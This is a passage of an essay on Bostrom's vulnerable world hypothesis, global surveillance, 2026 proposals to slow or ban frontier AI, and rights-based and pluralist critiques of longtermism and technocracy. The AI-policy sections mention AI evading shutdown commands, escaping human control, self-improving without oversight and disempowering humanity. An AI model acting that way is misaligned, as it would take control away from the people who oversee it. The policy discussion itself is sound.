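He also gives reasons to fear it. A despotic government could use the system to protect itself from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to hunt down people with unusual beliefs or ways of living. People who thought everything they said was recorded might become timid and conventional. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology or special interest group captured it, no rival country would be left to show a better way to live.

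Bostrom doubts that there would be time to introduce surveillance after a black ball appears. A monitoring system would take years to build, while somebody might work out how to misuse a new discovery within days of its publication. States could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be dangerous even if nobody intended to use it. One safeguard would be to design the system so that it works only when several independent parties agree. Bostrom thinks this may be technically possible but does not say how likely anyone is to achieve it.

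### Whether Bostrom recommends it

Readers disagree about whether Bostrom wants any of this or is only working out what a certain kind of technology would require, and the text supports both readings.

Bostrom offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against stronger surveillance and global governance. He explains that he says almost nothing about the drawbacks because they are already well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks them weak. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in some biology laboratories, or having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting people buy their own synthesis machines.

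Yet Bostrom also concludes that his analysis gives "a pro tanto reason" to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He tells people with influence over such matters to consider that fundamental change may be the only general protection, and adds that a somewhat higher risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, understandably calls the arrangement "Bostrom's proposal", but also stresses that Bostrom presents it as an extreme solution.

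Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball should make us more favourable to central control than we would otherwise be. He takes the strength of this reason to be roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. But he deliberately leaves out most of the drawbacks of central control, which a full recommendation would have to weigh.

### Replies to the hypothesis

One reply is that we are extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under present conditions. Nielsen, a physicist, calls this the Friendly World Hypothesis. He says he assumed it for most of his life but now doubts it. Nobody can survey all possible technologies, so people rely on intuition, which has a poor record here. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, insisted during the Second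 World War that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Nielsen illustrates the problem with an imaginary planet. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire and would find the idea absurd. Once they learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could set the whole surface alight, since magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the story's point is sound. A civilisation that has never met a black ball has only weak evidence that none exists, because the dangerous discoveries may require knowledge it does not have yet.

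In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to cases like easy nukes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

Tabarrok argues that free research also produces more beneficial technologies, some of which neutralise the dangerous ones. This is a good argument where defences are possible, as they often are against disease. It does not apply to Bostrom's example of a cheap bomb with no antidote, which faster research would bring sooner. So they disagree partly about which kind of danger to expect, which neither of them can know.

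Tabarrok's other point, that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic danger, is stronger, especially against people who put existential risk first. A civilisation that lost 15% of its people, as in Bostrom's devastation, would probably recover, but a permanent worldwide tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the world faces a 10% chance of devastation, and that one devastation in 20 would lead to extinction or permanent collapse. A perfect surveillance system would then reduce existential risk by half a percentage point. If the system had more than a 0.5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, anyone who followed maxipok should oppose it. Someone who cared mainly about people alive today might still accept it, to avoid a 10% chance of more than a billion deaths.

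A further objection concerns the condition that "technological development continues", since development can continue in many ways. A society might license some lines of research, confine others to a few secure laboratories, or require a defence before it allows a dangerous product. It would still invent things, but it would no longer draw balls blindly or need to monitor everyone. Bostrom accepts part of this, and suggests picturing balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour, so that people can leave some of them alone. But he replies that such measures protect us only against dangers we can foresee, and perhaps only for a time. That is true, but it matters only if unforeseeable black balls make up a large part of the total risk.

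Nielsen also suspects that there are "other ways out", though he does not yet know which is most promising. He wants to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions, including markets, while directing research towards protective technology. Markets supply too little safety, because a company bears only part of the harm it causes. He therefore suggests taxing AI companies for the damage their products do, much as a carbon tax charges polluters. His approach is close to d/acc, the programme to speed up defensive and decentralised technology.

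If some surveillance proves necessary, Nielsen would like it to be "provably beneficial", meaning that it would look only for catastrophic threats and that very strong technical and legal guarantees would protect people's freedoms. He is somewhat encouraged that governments have designed surveillance badly so far, because this leaves plenty of room for improvement. Few have allowed outside oversight or divided the work among people with different motives. But neither Nielsen nor Bostrom has shown how the guarantees would survive a government determined to remove them.

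### Proposals for controlling AI in 2026

The main proposals of 2026 are all about AI. Unlike the Panopticon, they would restrict AI developers rather than monitor whole populations. They vary a great deal in how much they would forbid and who would be in charge.

The lightest proposal is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies. It had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later had 1,171. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signatories believe that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They describe the problem that Bostrom classed as Type 2a, in which competition stops each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the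 US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they do not ask for the slowdown itself.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, signed the letter and then went further. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that work on safety could keep up. Two months later he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Its main terms are as follows:

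- Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
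- After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. His plan would give a national government real power over private research, but it would leave several companies competing and other checks in place. Amodei says that US states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario's Second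 Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks these terms are too weak. His group's model estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days on every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, but even delays twice as long would fall far short of the "many years" that Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks safety requires. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If China would not agree, he would let development resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. His dispute with Amodei is thus largely about how hard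 the technical problem is. One country can slow down alone if making superintelligent AI safe takes a year or two of extra work, but it needs its rivals' agreement if the work takes a decade.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence, rather than only slow progress towards it. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Because a system need only match human performance, the ban would cover systems well below what most people understand by superintelligence. How much current research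 it covers would depend on how a regulator interprets "broad range".

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had set up rules and a review process. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Under Amodei's plan, by contrast, the government would need grounds to block a model. The department would oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what they call the corporate death penalty, presumably forced dissolution. The United States would also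 seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere else.

Governments could also centralise control by building the technology together. In January 2026, Forethought published *The International AGI Project Series*, a set of papers on whether several governments should jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers possible terms for such a project, concentrating on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. One model for it is Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran communications satellites, treating them as commercial infrastructure and not as weapons.

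In *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill compares this idea with a project run by the US government alone, a global one led by the United Nations, and private development under regulation. He tentatively thinks an international project is the most desirable feasible option, but says he is not confident. He worries that it would be slower and more bureaucratic than well-regulated companies, make worse decisions and concentrate power more. Forethought says the series is work in progress and that it does not currently plan to pursue this line of research.

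Whether an international project is heavier control than a ban depends on what one is worried about. Sanders and Casar would forbid more, but if their ban worked, nobody would have a superintelligence to rule with. An international project would give one organisation the most powerful technology ever made. *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the question of what happens after someone builds AGI, and Forethought has also discussed whether the first developer could become a world government in practice, without a treaty. That developer could also be a private company or a single country, which is part of the case for an international project. A coalition whose members all have votes would at least divide power to some extent.

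### How far these arguments depend on utilitarianism

None of the 2026 proposals depends on a utilitarian premise. The employees who signed the letter appeal to the danger of losing control of AI, which almost any moral theory would treat as serious. Amodei weighs cures for disease and economic growth against the risks, but he also treats keeping the technology away from authoritarian governments as important in itself, and he doesn't calculate the value of future lives. Sanders, in an interview with Cappelletti, appeals to self-government as much as to welfare when he asks whether people really want a superintelligence that could act "independently of human control".

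MacAskill's work is the most closely connected to longtermism, but a liberal who rejected longtermism could share his preference for a coalition of democracies and his fear of concentrated power.

Bostrom's argument comes closest to utilitarian reasoning, because he treats the loss of privacy and independence as a harm that preventing a large enough disaster could outweigh. Many people who believe in rights would agree with him about easy nukes after seeing several cities destroyed. Only someone who thought privacy must never be violated, whatever the consequences, would have to reject surveillance. Utilitarians and believers in rights disagree more when the danger is uncertain. A utilitarian should accept surveillance as soon as its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is probably false. Someone who thinks that rights give way only to prevent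 a disaster could reasonably demand strong evidence that one is coming. Bostrom would reply that by the time such evidence exists, it may be too late to build the surveillance system.

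## The case from rights, democracy and diverse values

Pluralists object to deciding about surveillance on utilitarian grounds, however good the estimates are. They deny that anyone can rank everything a society cares about by its effect on a single quantity, such as total welfare or the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

### Plural values and individual rights

Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), first given as a lecture in 1958, starts from the fact that people disagree about how to live. If they agreed on their ends, Berlin says, only technical questions about means would remain, and experts could settle those. He did not think better reasoning would end the disagreement, because liberty, equality, justice, happiness and security are all real goods, and more of one often means less of another. A government may be right to save lives by confining people to their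 homes during an epidemic, but those people still lose their liberty.

Berlin also blamed many of history's mass killings on the belief that all good things fit together in one final solution. People who think they know the way to a perfect future can justify almost any sacrifice in the present. Still, he accepted that a society has to weigh liberty against security, so value pluralism alone does not rule out surveillance, though it does rule out claiming that a calculation has settled the matter.

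John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), objected to the way utilitarians add up gains and losses. It makes sense for a person to accept pain at the dentist today to avoid worse pain next year, because the same person benefits. Rawls argued that utilitarians reason about a whole society as if it were one person. But if some people suffer so that others can gain, those who suffer get nothing in return. Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons. It is especially strong against Bostrom's sum, in which 10¹⁶ possible future lives could outweigh almost anything a government did to the people alive now.

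Robert Nozick drew a stricter conclusion in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that there are only individual people, each with one life, and no larger social being that sacrifices something for its own later good. Rights are therefore side constraints on the pursuit of every goal, even the goal of protecting rights. If framing one innocent man would stop a mob from killing five others, someone who wanted to minimise rights violations would frame him, but Nozick's view forbids it. Essential Scholars (2022) traces these constraints to our capacity to shape our lives by our own plan, a capacity that others ignore when they use us merely as a means.

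Nozick went on to argue that the only legitimate state is a minimal one that protects life, liberty, property and contracts. Rawls defended a much larger state that redistributes wealth, so one can take the separateness of persons seriously without being a libertarian.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the field

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raised similar objections to the study of existential risk in "Democratising Risk" (2021), which they revised as a book chapter in 2024. Both were insiders, Cremer at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, the hope for posthumans, such as cyborgs or digital minds, with longer and better lives than ours; total utilitarianism, according to which adding happy people makes the world better; and strong longtermism.

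Together these beliefs imply that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value and that we have an overwhelming duty not to lose it. Cremer and Kemp note that not every publication using this approach explicitly supports every part of it, but they find a significant number of its elements in the field's most widely read works.

They think these beliefs are built into the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's original account includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", meaning the greatest feasible control over nature. By that definition, if humanity lived for the next billion years in a fair and sustainable society but never made another major technological advance, this would be an existential catastrophe, as extinction in a nuclear war next year would be. Many people would find it strange to put the two in the same category.

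Ord's definition is more neutral, because it refers only to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He proposes that we first make ourselves safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" to decide what our potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that this gets the order wrong because, apart from extinction, we can't tell which outcomes to guard against until we have decided which futures are bad. Nearly everyone would agree that a nuclear winter is bad, but people would disagree about a world that permanently gave up advanced AI. A transhumanist would think it had lost almost everything, while someone who cared most about equality or virtue might see little wrong with it.

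Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to study the likelihood of extinction and other catastrophes separately from the question of which futures are worth having. This would at least prevent some confusion, because journalists often report Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, although it also covers catastrophes that people would survive.

Cremer and Kemp add that few people share the techno-utopian outlook. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and total utilitarians are a small part of that group. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view can be true, but they worry that the field relies on one view despite uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. Some philosophers handle this uncertainty by weighting each theory by its probability and by how much is at stake if it is true. But if the future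 population may be vast, far more is at stake under total utilitarianism than under its rivals, so it tends to outweigh them even if we think it is probably false.

### How protection can become a danger

Attempts to prevent a catastrophe can create new dangers, which Cremer and Kemp call response risk. They expect this risk to be especially high when the threat is extinction, because greater fear makes emergency powers easier to justify. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still supported much of the country's surveillance two decades later. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and to keep far more military information secret. Cremer and Kemp doubt that the secrecy did much to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

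They also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died when governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. This is weaker evidence than the historical cases, since a government that is coping badly has more reason to use such powers. A better argument is that armies, powerful states and large technology companies, which build many of the most dangerous technologies, would also run the surveillance.

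Cremer and Kemp want democratic checks on any such policy. Citizens' assemblies, whose members hear from experts and debate, would examine proposals for reducing risk, and a wider group of citizens would then have to approve them. They also want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly, recruit colleagues with different backgrounds and values, and ask the public what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp expect more diverse groups to make fewer mistakes. They also expect voters to restrain policy, because hardly anyone would agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of settling other galaxies.

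### How effective altruists received the paper

When Cremer and Kemp posted the paper on the effective altruists' forum at the end of 2021, Cremer wrote that it was the 28th version. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. By her account, many reviewers gave careful and helpful criticism, but others, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared that the paper would offend the movement's main funders. She wrote that she and Kemp had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it.

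Several funders replied that they would not hold it against anyone, and MacAskill offered to pay for more work of this kind. One commenter at first doubted that anyone had given such a warning, but after speaking privately with Cremer was convinced that people of some standing had. Both accounts can be true, because researchers can censor themselves to please donors who never asked them to.

Émile Torres, a fierce public critic of longtermism, later revealed their work on an early version of Cremer and Kemp's paper, and a commenter accused the pair of hiding it. Cremer answered that she and Kemp had parted with Torres over tone and content and then written an entirely different paper. She also admitted they had worried that effective altruists would dismiss any paper with Torres's name on it.

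Some commenters on Cremer and Kemp's post thought the paper misrepresented Bostrom by calling surveillance his "preferred solution". They pointed out that his argument is conditional on the vulnerable world hypothesis, which he is unsure is true, and that he describes the dangers of surveillance himself. Cremer replied that what matters is how readers understand Bostrom. He had published in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and had presented similar ideas in a popular magazine and a TED talk. Here she defends a different charge from the one in the paper, because an author can be careless about how politicians might use an argument without preferring the policy it describes.

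Another reply was that people with very different values would reach similar conclusions. A commenter imagined someone who only wants eight billion ordinary humans to keep living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and who gives future generations 1% of the weight of people alive now. If each person lives 80 years, that future contains ten trillion lives, which at 1% count as much as 100 billion present ones. This person would have good reason to support much of the same work on pandemics and AI.

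Cremer and Kemp had already accepted that extinction is bad on many moral theories. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future births. So the reply is effective against people who dismiss extinction as a niche concern, which Cremer and Kemp do not. They disagree with the field mostly about outcomes short of extinction, such as permanent technological stagnation, and about how much people today should give up to avoid them.

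Commenters also objected to the appeal to democracy, pointing out that most people once held terrible views about women, animals and other races, and that reformers such as Jeremy Bentham were right to oppose them. This shows that majorities are often wrong, but Bentham was trying to persuade people, and exposing them to a risk they have rejected needs a stronger justification. A harder problem is that future generations cannot vote. Anyone who thinks they matter as much as living people could call an assembly of living citizens unrepresentative, and Cremer and Kemp have no real answer to this.

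Their support for banning some technologies is also in tension with their fear of central power. They cite a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification as evidence that bans can work. One commenter replied that technical difficulties and a lack of commercial interest may have held that technology back more than the treaty did. Others argued that a worldwide ban requires some global authority and some loss of personal freedom. How much freedom people would lose depends on the technology. Inspectors can visit large computing centres without watching everyone, but such visits could not stop people from making a bomb out of household materials.

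### Crary and AlgorithmWatch

Cremer and Kemp want to improve the study of existential risk and call themselves longtermists, though not techno-utopian ones. The philosopher Alice Crary rejects effective altruism as a whole. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), she argues that the movement has succeeded mainly because it is compatible with political and economic institutions that cause some of the harms it addresses. She accepts that many of its members are sincere, but calls the movement "a straightforward example of moral corruption".

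Crary takes animal charities as an example. She says evaluators linked to effective altruism direct money to groups they consider effective, while other groups lose funding or change their missions to score better. Many advocates object, but often quietly because they fear upsetting donors.

Crary also thinks that talk of doing the "most good" is confused. She draws on philosophers such as Elizabeth Anscombe, Iris Murdoch and Philippa Foot, who denied that morality is about bringing about the best state of affairs. This objection is more radical than Cremer and Kemp's, because it applies to ranking poverty charities as well as to Bostrom's sum. It is hard to accept in simple cases. If two charities hand out the same mosquito nets and one does it for half the price, a donor doesn't need to be a consequentialist to prefer the cheaper one. The objection is more convincing when the ranking compares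 very different things, such as a gain in welfare and the loss of a right.

AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Berlin, is more concerned with AI policy. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) complain that people who regard superintelligence as inevitable ask how to align it with human values instead of whether anyone should build it. They also object to treating experts' guesses about unprecedented events like probabilities derived from repeated coin flips. And they argue that although everyone opposes extinction, focusing on it is not neutral, because the calculations behind that priority leave out dignity and rights, which do not become more important in proportion to the number of future people.

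Loi and colleagues suspect that longtermists overlook dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could make it harder for countries to cooperate, and they might then fail to deal with an existential threat. They say this bias needs more empirical research. Cremer and Kemp mainly want to change who decides about existential risk, while AlgorithmWatch wants more attention for harms AI is already causing. Its work includes methods for assessing how an AI system affects fundamental rights, and investigations of election misinformation and algorithmic discrimination.

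The complaint about inevitability fits some company executives, but not those who want to pause or ban superintelligence because they fear extinction. Loi and colleagues also claim that real dialogue is impossible while longtermists rely on their present methods, which goes too far because Greaves and MacAskill accept that serious rights limit what we may do for the sake of the future. But they cannot derive from their calculation which rights those are or how strong they are, so they need another basis for these limits.

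### Two safety measures and three tests

Pluralists can support strong measures against catastrophe. One way to prevent an engineered pandemic is a law that requires companies selling made-to-order DNA to check every order for dangerous sequences and verify who the buyer is. Another is constant surveillance of every person, as in Bostrom's thought experiment.

The expected-value test compares total benefits with total costs. Suppose DNA screening costs $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people by one in 10,000. It would save 1,000 lives a year in expectation, at $100,000 each, which is far less than US regulators are often willing to spend to save a life. At Bostrom's figure of $140 per person, universal surveillance would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. If it lowered the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 1.2 billion people by one in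 1,000, it would save 1.2 million lives a year in expectation, at a little under $1 million each, which is also cheap by that standard.

To reject surveillance given these figures, a utilitarian would have to put a value on everyone's privacy and estimate the chance that the system would lead to permanent tyranny. Nobody can do either with much confidence. Counting the far future makes the problem worse, because a tiny change in the estimated risk of tyranny could then reverse the conclusion.

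The next question is whether each measure violates a side constraint. Screening costs DNA companies some money, and biologists lose some time and confidentiality. But nobody has a right to buy the parts of a deadly virus without answering questions. Even Nozick thought people may forbid activities that endanger others, provided they compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. On this view, a government might pay the extra costs of small laboratories.

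Surveillance, by contrast, amounts to searching everyone all the time, even at home, without any reason to suspect them. If one person in a million would start a pandemic, the police would have to watch 999,999 harmless people for each dangerous one. People who believe in rights usually accept restraining someone who threatens others, but a commenter on Cremer and Kemp's post suggested that the chance of any particular person being such a threat is probably too low to justify harming them.

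The last test is whether we could justify the measure to each person it affects. It comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Scanlon compares individuals' objections one by one instead of adding them up. A biologist who waits a few days for an order has a much weaker objection than someone a pandemic would kill, so screening passes the test.

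Under surveillance, everyone would lose their privacy for life. On the figures above, each person's yearly risk of death would fall by about 0.015 percentage points, which is roughly an American's yearly risk of dying on the road. Few people would wear a camera around their neck for the rest of their lives to eliminate that risk. Dissidents in a dictatorship would have an even stronger objection, because the system would help the police find them.

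This test favours pluralists less if we compare the harms people eventually suffer instead of the risks they face beforehand, because someone who dies in a preventable pandemic has lost more than someone who has lived under surveillance. Philosophers disagree about which comparison is right. But pluralists can also treat a screening law differently from constant surveillance because people can campaign to repeal the law, while under constant surveillance even starting a campaign might be dangerous.

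### If only a rights violation could prevent extinction

Pluralists face a harder question if no acceptable measure would work. In one thought experiment, a virus is about to kill everyone except one man, who is immune. Doctors could make a cure from his blood, but he refuses to give any. Someone who believed that rights were absolute would have to let the rest of humanity die. Very few people would accept that conclusion, and Nozick did not commit himself to it. He wrote in a footnote that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether side constraints hold even when violating them would prevent a moral catastrophe.

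Many philosophers answer that rights hold until the harm of respecting them passes some threshold, but it is hard to say where that threshold should be. If the doctors may take the man's blood by force to save eight billion people, may they do it to save eight thousand, or eight?

The threshold also can't be only a number of expected deaths. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone alive amounts to eight million expected deaths, and if we include Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to ten million. Almost any speculative threat would then justify suspending people's rights. Pluralists who accept a threshold therefore need further conditions, such as strong evidence that the danger is real and that nothing milder would prevent it.

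Human rights law already contains conditions of this kind. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, allows governments to suspend some rights, including privacy, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It never allows them to suspend the bans on torture and slavery. Under Berlin's pluralism, something of value is lost even when a violation is justified. The doctors may be right to take the man's blood, but they still owe him an apology and compensation.

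These conditions work well for the virus, because everyone can see the danger, but with an invention that gives no warning, proof might come too late. Pluralists can support early precautions that violate nobody's rights, such as DNA screening, stockpiles of protective equipment and limits on the most dangerous experiments. These might remove much of the risk, but nobody can promise they would remove all of it. Someone who refuses constant surveillance until there is strong evidence of a threat must therefore accept a somewhat higher chance of extinction, much as free societies accept some murders that a police state could prevent.

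## The case against technocracy and the pluralist alternatives

Rights limit what experts may do to people even when the experts have their facts right. Glen Weyl, who designs voting systems and markets, objects to technocracy (rule by experts) on the separate ground that experts left to themselves get important facts wrong.

### Weyl's argument about knowledge

In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl argues that a model has to leave things out, since one that captured everything would be as complicated as the world and no help in understanding it. Experts cannot know in advance which omissions will matter, and because they tend to come from similar backgrounds, they overlook the same things. Farmers, tenants or borrowers may notice a problem long before the experts do, but they can communicate it only through votes, prices or survey answers, which leave out much of what they know. Weyl points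 out that experts would never accept these limits among themselves, since they share ideas by writing papers and arguing in seminars.

Weyl's most extreme example is the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the early 1930s. He says Stalin's planners meant to take only surplus grain, to pay for industry, but took food and seed that people needed to survive. They dismissed early warnings as nationalist sabotage and punished the people who gave them. Historians still disagree about how far Stalin intended the deaths. If he did intend them, the famine is more an example of tyranny than of planners' ignorance.

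Russia in the 1990s fits the argument better. The Western economists who helped privatise its industries distrusted central planning and thought markets would avoid its mistakes. But somebody still had to decide how to sell the factories, and a small group did so with hardly any public consultation. Much of the property ended up with a few oligarchs.

If voters can judge experts only by results, they can't object to a bad design until it has done harm. Weyl wants outsiders to criticise designs while experts are still working on them, so outsiders must be able to understand them. He calls this property of a design legibility, and he would give up some performance to get it. For example, he prefers websites that list houses at a stated price to government auctions of radio frequencies, which few non-specialists can follow.

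Weyl applies this to effective altruism and to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He complains that effective altruists dismiss arguments that aren't in their quantitative style, and that their condescension feeds populist anger, which makes political catastrophe more likely. He compares alignment to asking how to ensure that a brilliant dictator serves the public. Most democrats would answer that nobody should be dictator. Weyl would likewise build institutions that stop any AI, or any small group controlling one, from holding so much power.

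The comparison works well as long as we can choose whether such an AI exists. If somebody might build one anyway, we have good reason to want it to be benevolent too. In *Response to Glen Weyl on Technocracy and the Rationalist Community*, a sympathetic reader adds that a hostile superintelligence with advanced technology would not need to obey human laws, so the institutions that restrain companies and states might not restrain it.

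### The exchange with Scott Alexander

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Weyl in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander belongs to the rationalist community, a loose online movement devoted to better reasoning, which Weyl had criticised along with effective altruism. He thinks critics of technocracy keep citing the same few disasters, and he offers five other cases: compulsory vaccination, school desegregation, the US interstate highways, climate policy and coronavirus lockdowns. In Victorian England, tens of thousands of people attended rallies against the smallpox vaccine. In the United States, nine unelected judges ordered schools to desegregate, and some communities resisted violently. Few people today regret either policy, though a critic could describe both as experts imposing abstract schemes on people who did not want them.

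Alexander also objects that Weyl's examples of failure do not fit his own definition of technocrats, which is based partly on their formal training and their use of data and experiments. Robert Moses, who drove highways through New York, had no training in planning. Weyl considers the planned capital of Brasília a monument to technocratic arrogance, but Oscar Niemeyer did not test his ideas for it by building a trial village and comparing it with an ordinary one. Such cases are evidence against untested grand plans, but we can learn little from them about charities that run randomised trials of mosquito nets.

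He proposes to split "technocracy" into five separate questions:

- whether someone plans a system from above or lets it evolve
- whether a fixed rule or human judgment makes the decisions
- how democratic the government is
- whether expert or popular opinion prevails
- whether planners consult the people a policy will affect.

Alexander is most interested in fixed rules because he thinks they protect people from biased officials. A simple algorithm for drawing electoral districts might slightly favour one party, but a committee of partisans can skew every boundary. He also cites research in which a formula diagnosed psychosis better than doctors did. Doctors who used the formula to aid their own judgment usually still did worse than the formula alone.

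Recent events supported Alexander's defense of effective altruism. In 2019 Weyl had listed biological catastrophes among the movement's "extremely unlikely" worries, and a few months later Covid-19 began to spread. Open Philanthropy had by then spent almost $50 million on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. One pandemic can't vindicate a whole method, but in this case people did use rough calculations to identify a danger that most politicians neglected.

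In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he did not fully understand what rationalists believe. He also denied opposing formal mechanisms, since he had spent his career designing them and had meant the essay partly as self-criticism. But he rejected two of the counterexamples. He said desegregation came from decades of activism in the communities concerned. He also thought Taiwan had handled the coronavirus best, and one of its leaders was Audrey Tang, a digital minister who had seen the rationalist movement in Silicon Valley and disliked it.

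Both replies are only partly convincing. Activists won desegregation partly by persuading judges to overrule local majorities, so it is an awkward example for anyone who wants affected communities to decide. Taiwan's success is weak evidence for its style of democracy, because Taiwan is also an island and had learned from the 2003 SARS outbreak.

Alexander and Weyl never settled whether a fixed rule is neutral. Alexander trusts rules because anyone can inspect them. Weyl thinks people who talk of "mechanism" are claiming that only their own way of reasoning is free of bias, and are excusing themselves from answering people who reason differently. In practice they could agree on a short rule that everyone understands, but they would disagree about a complicated one that performed better and that few voters could follow.

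GiveWell does well by this standard because, as a commenter on the *Response* pointed out, it publishes recordings of its board meetings. Longtermists' estimates of future lives do much worse.

The *Response* also questions whether legibility would achieve much. It asks how an ordinary person is supposed to help fix corruption in radio-frequency auctions, and notes that voters may find a leader's charisma easier to read than their competence. It recommends instead paying critics to find flaws in a new institution, then testing it on a small scale. Weyl could accept both suggestions, since he also wants small experiments.

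### What pluralists want instead

In *Why I Am a Pluralist*, Weyl describes two kinds of pluralism, institutional and epistemic. Institutional pluralists treat groups such as churches, unions and cities as important in themselves, and would let each run the matters that mainly concern it. Epistemic pluralists take a similar view of knowledge. For example, economists tend to start from individuals and scarce private goods, and sociologists from groups and shared goods. Weyl would rather the two disciplines worked together on particular problems, and does not expect anyone to merge them into a single theory.

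His proposals rest mainly on the idea that agreement between people who usually disagree should count for more than agreement between people who think alike. If a hundred people get their news from one source, they will probably make the same mistakes, so their agreement is little better evidence than one person's opinion. They are less likely to share mistakes if their sources differ.

A similar argument applies to power. Counting every vote equally gives organised groups more than an equal share of it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explains why in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024), a review of a book by Weyl and Tang. If 10,000 people vote independently, most of their votes cancel out, and the typical margin is only about 100. A bloc of 100 people who always vote together can therefore have as much influence as all 10,000.

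Weyl admits that pluralist institutions have a mixed history. His examples include Lebanon, which divides offices between religious communities, and the system of representation by industry that the statistician Corrado Gini designed for Mussolini. He therefore adds that groups must answer to their members, cooperate with other groups and be free to change. He also concedes that the institutions he favors may be too complicated for the public to understand and accept. This problem closely resembles his complaint about technocrats, and he calls it perhaps the most serious challenge. He proposes experimenting in cities, companies and online communities, and expects simpler versions to be good enough.

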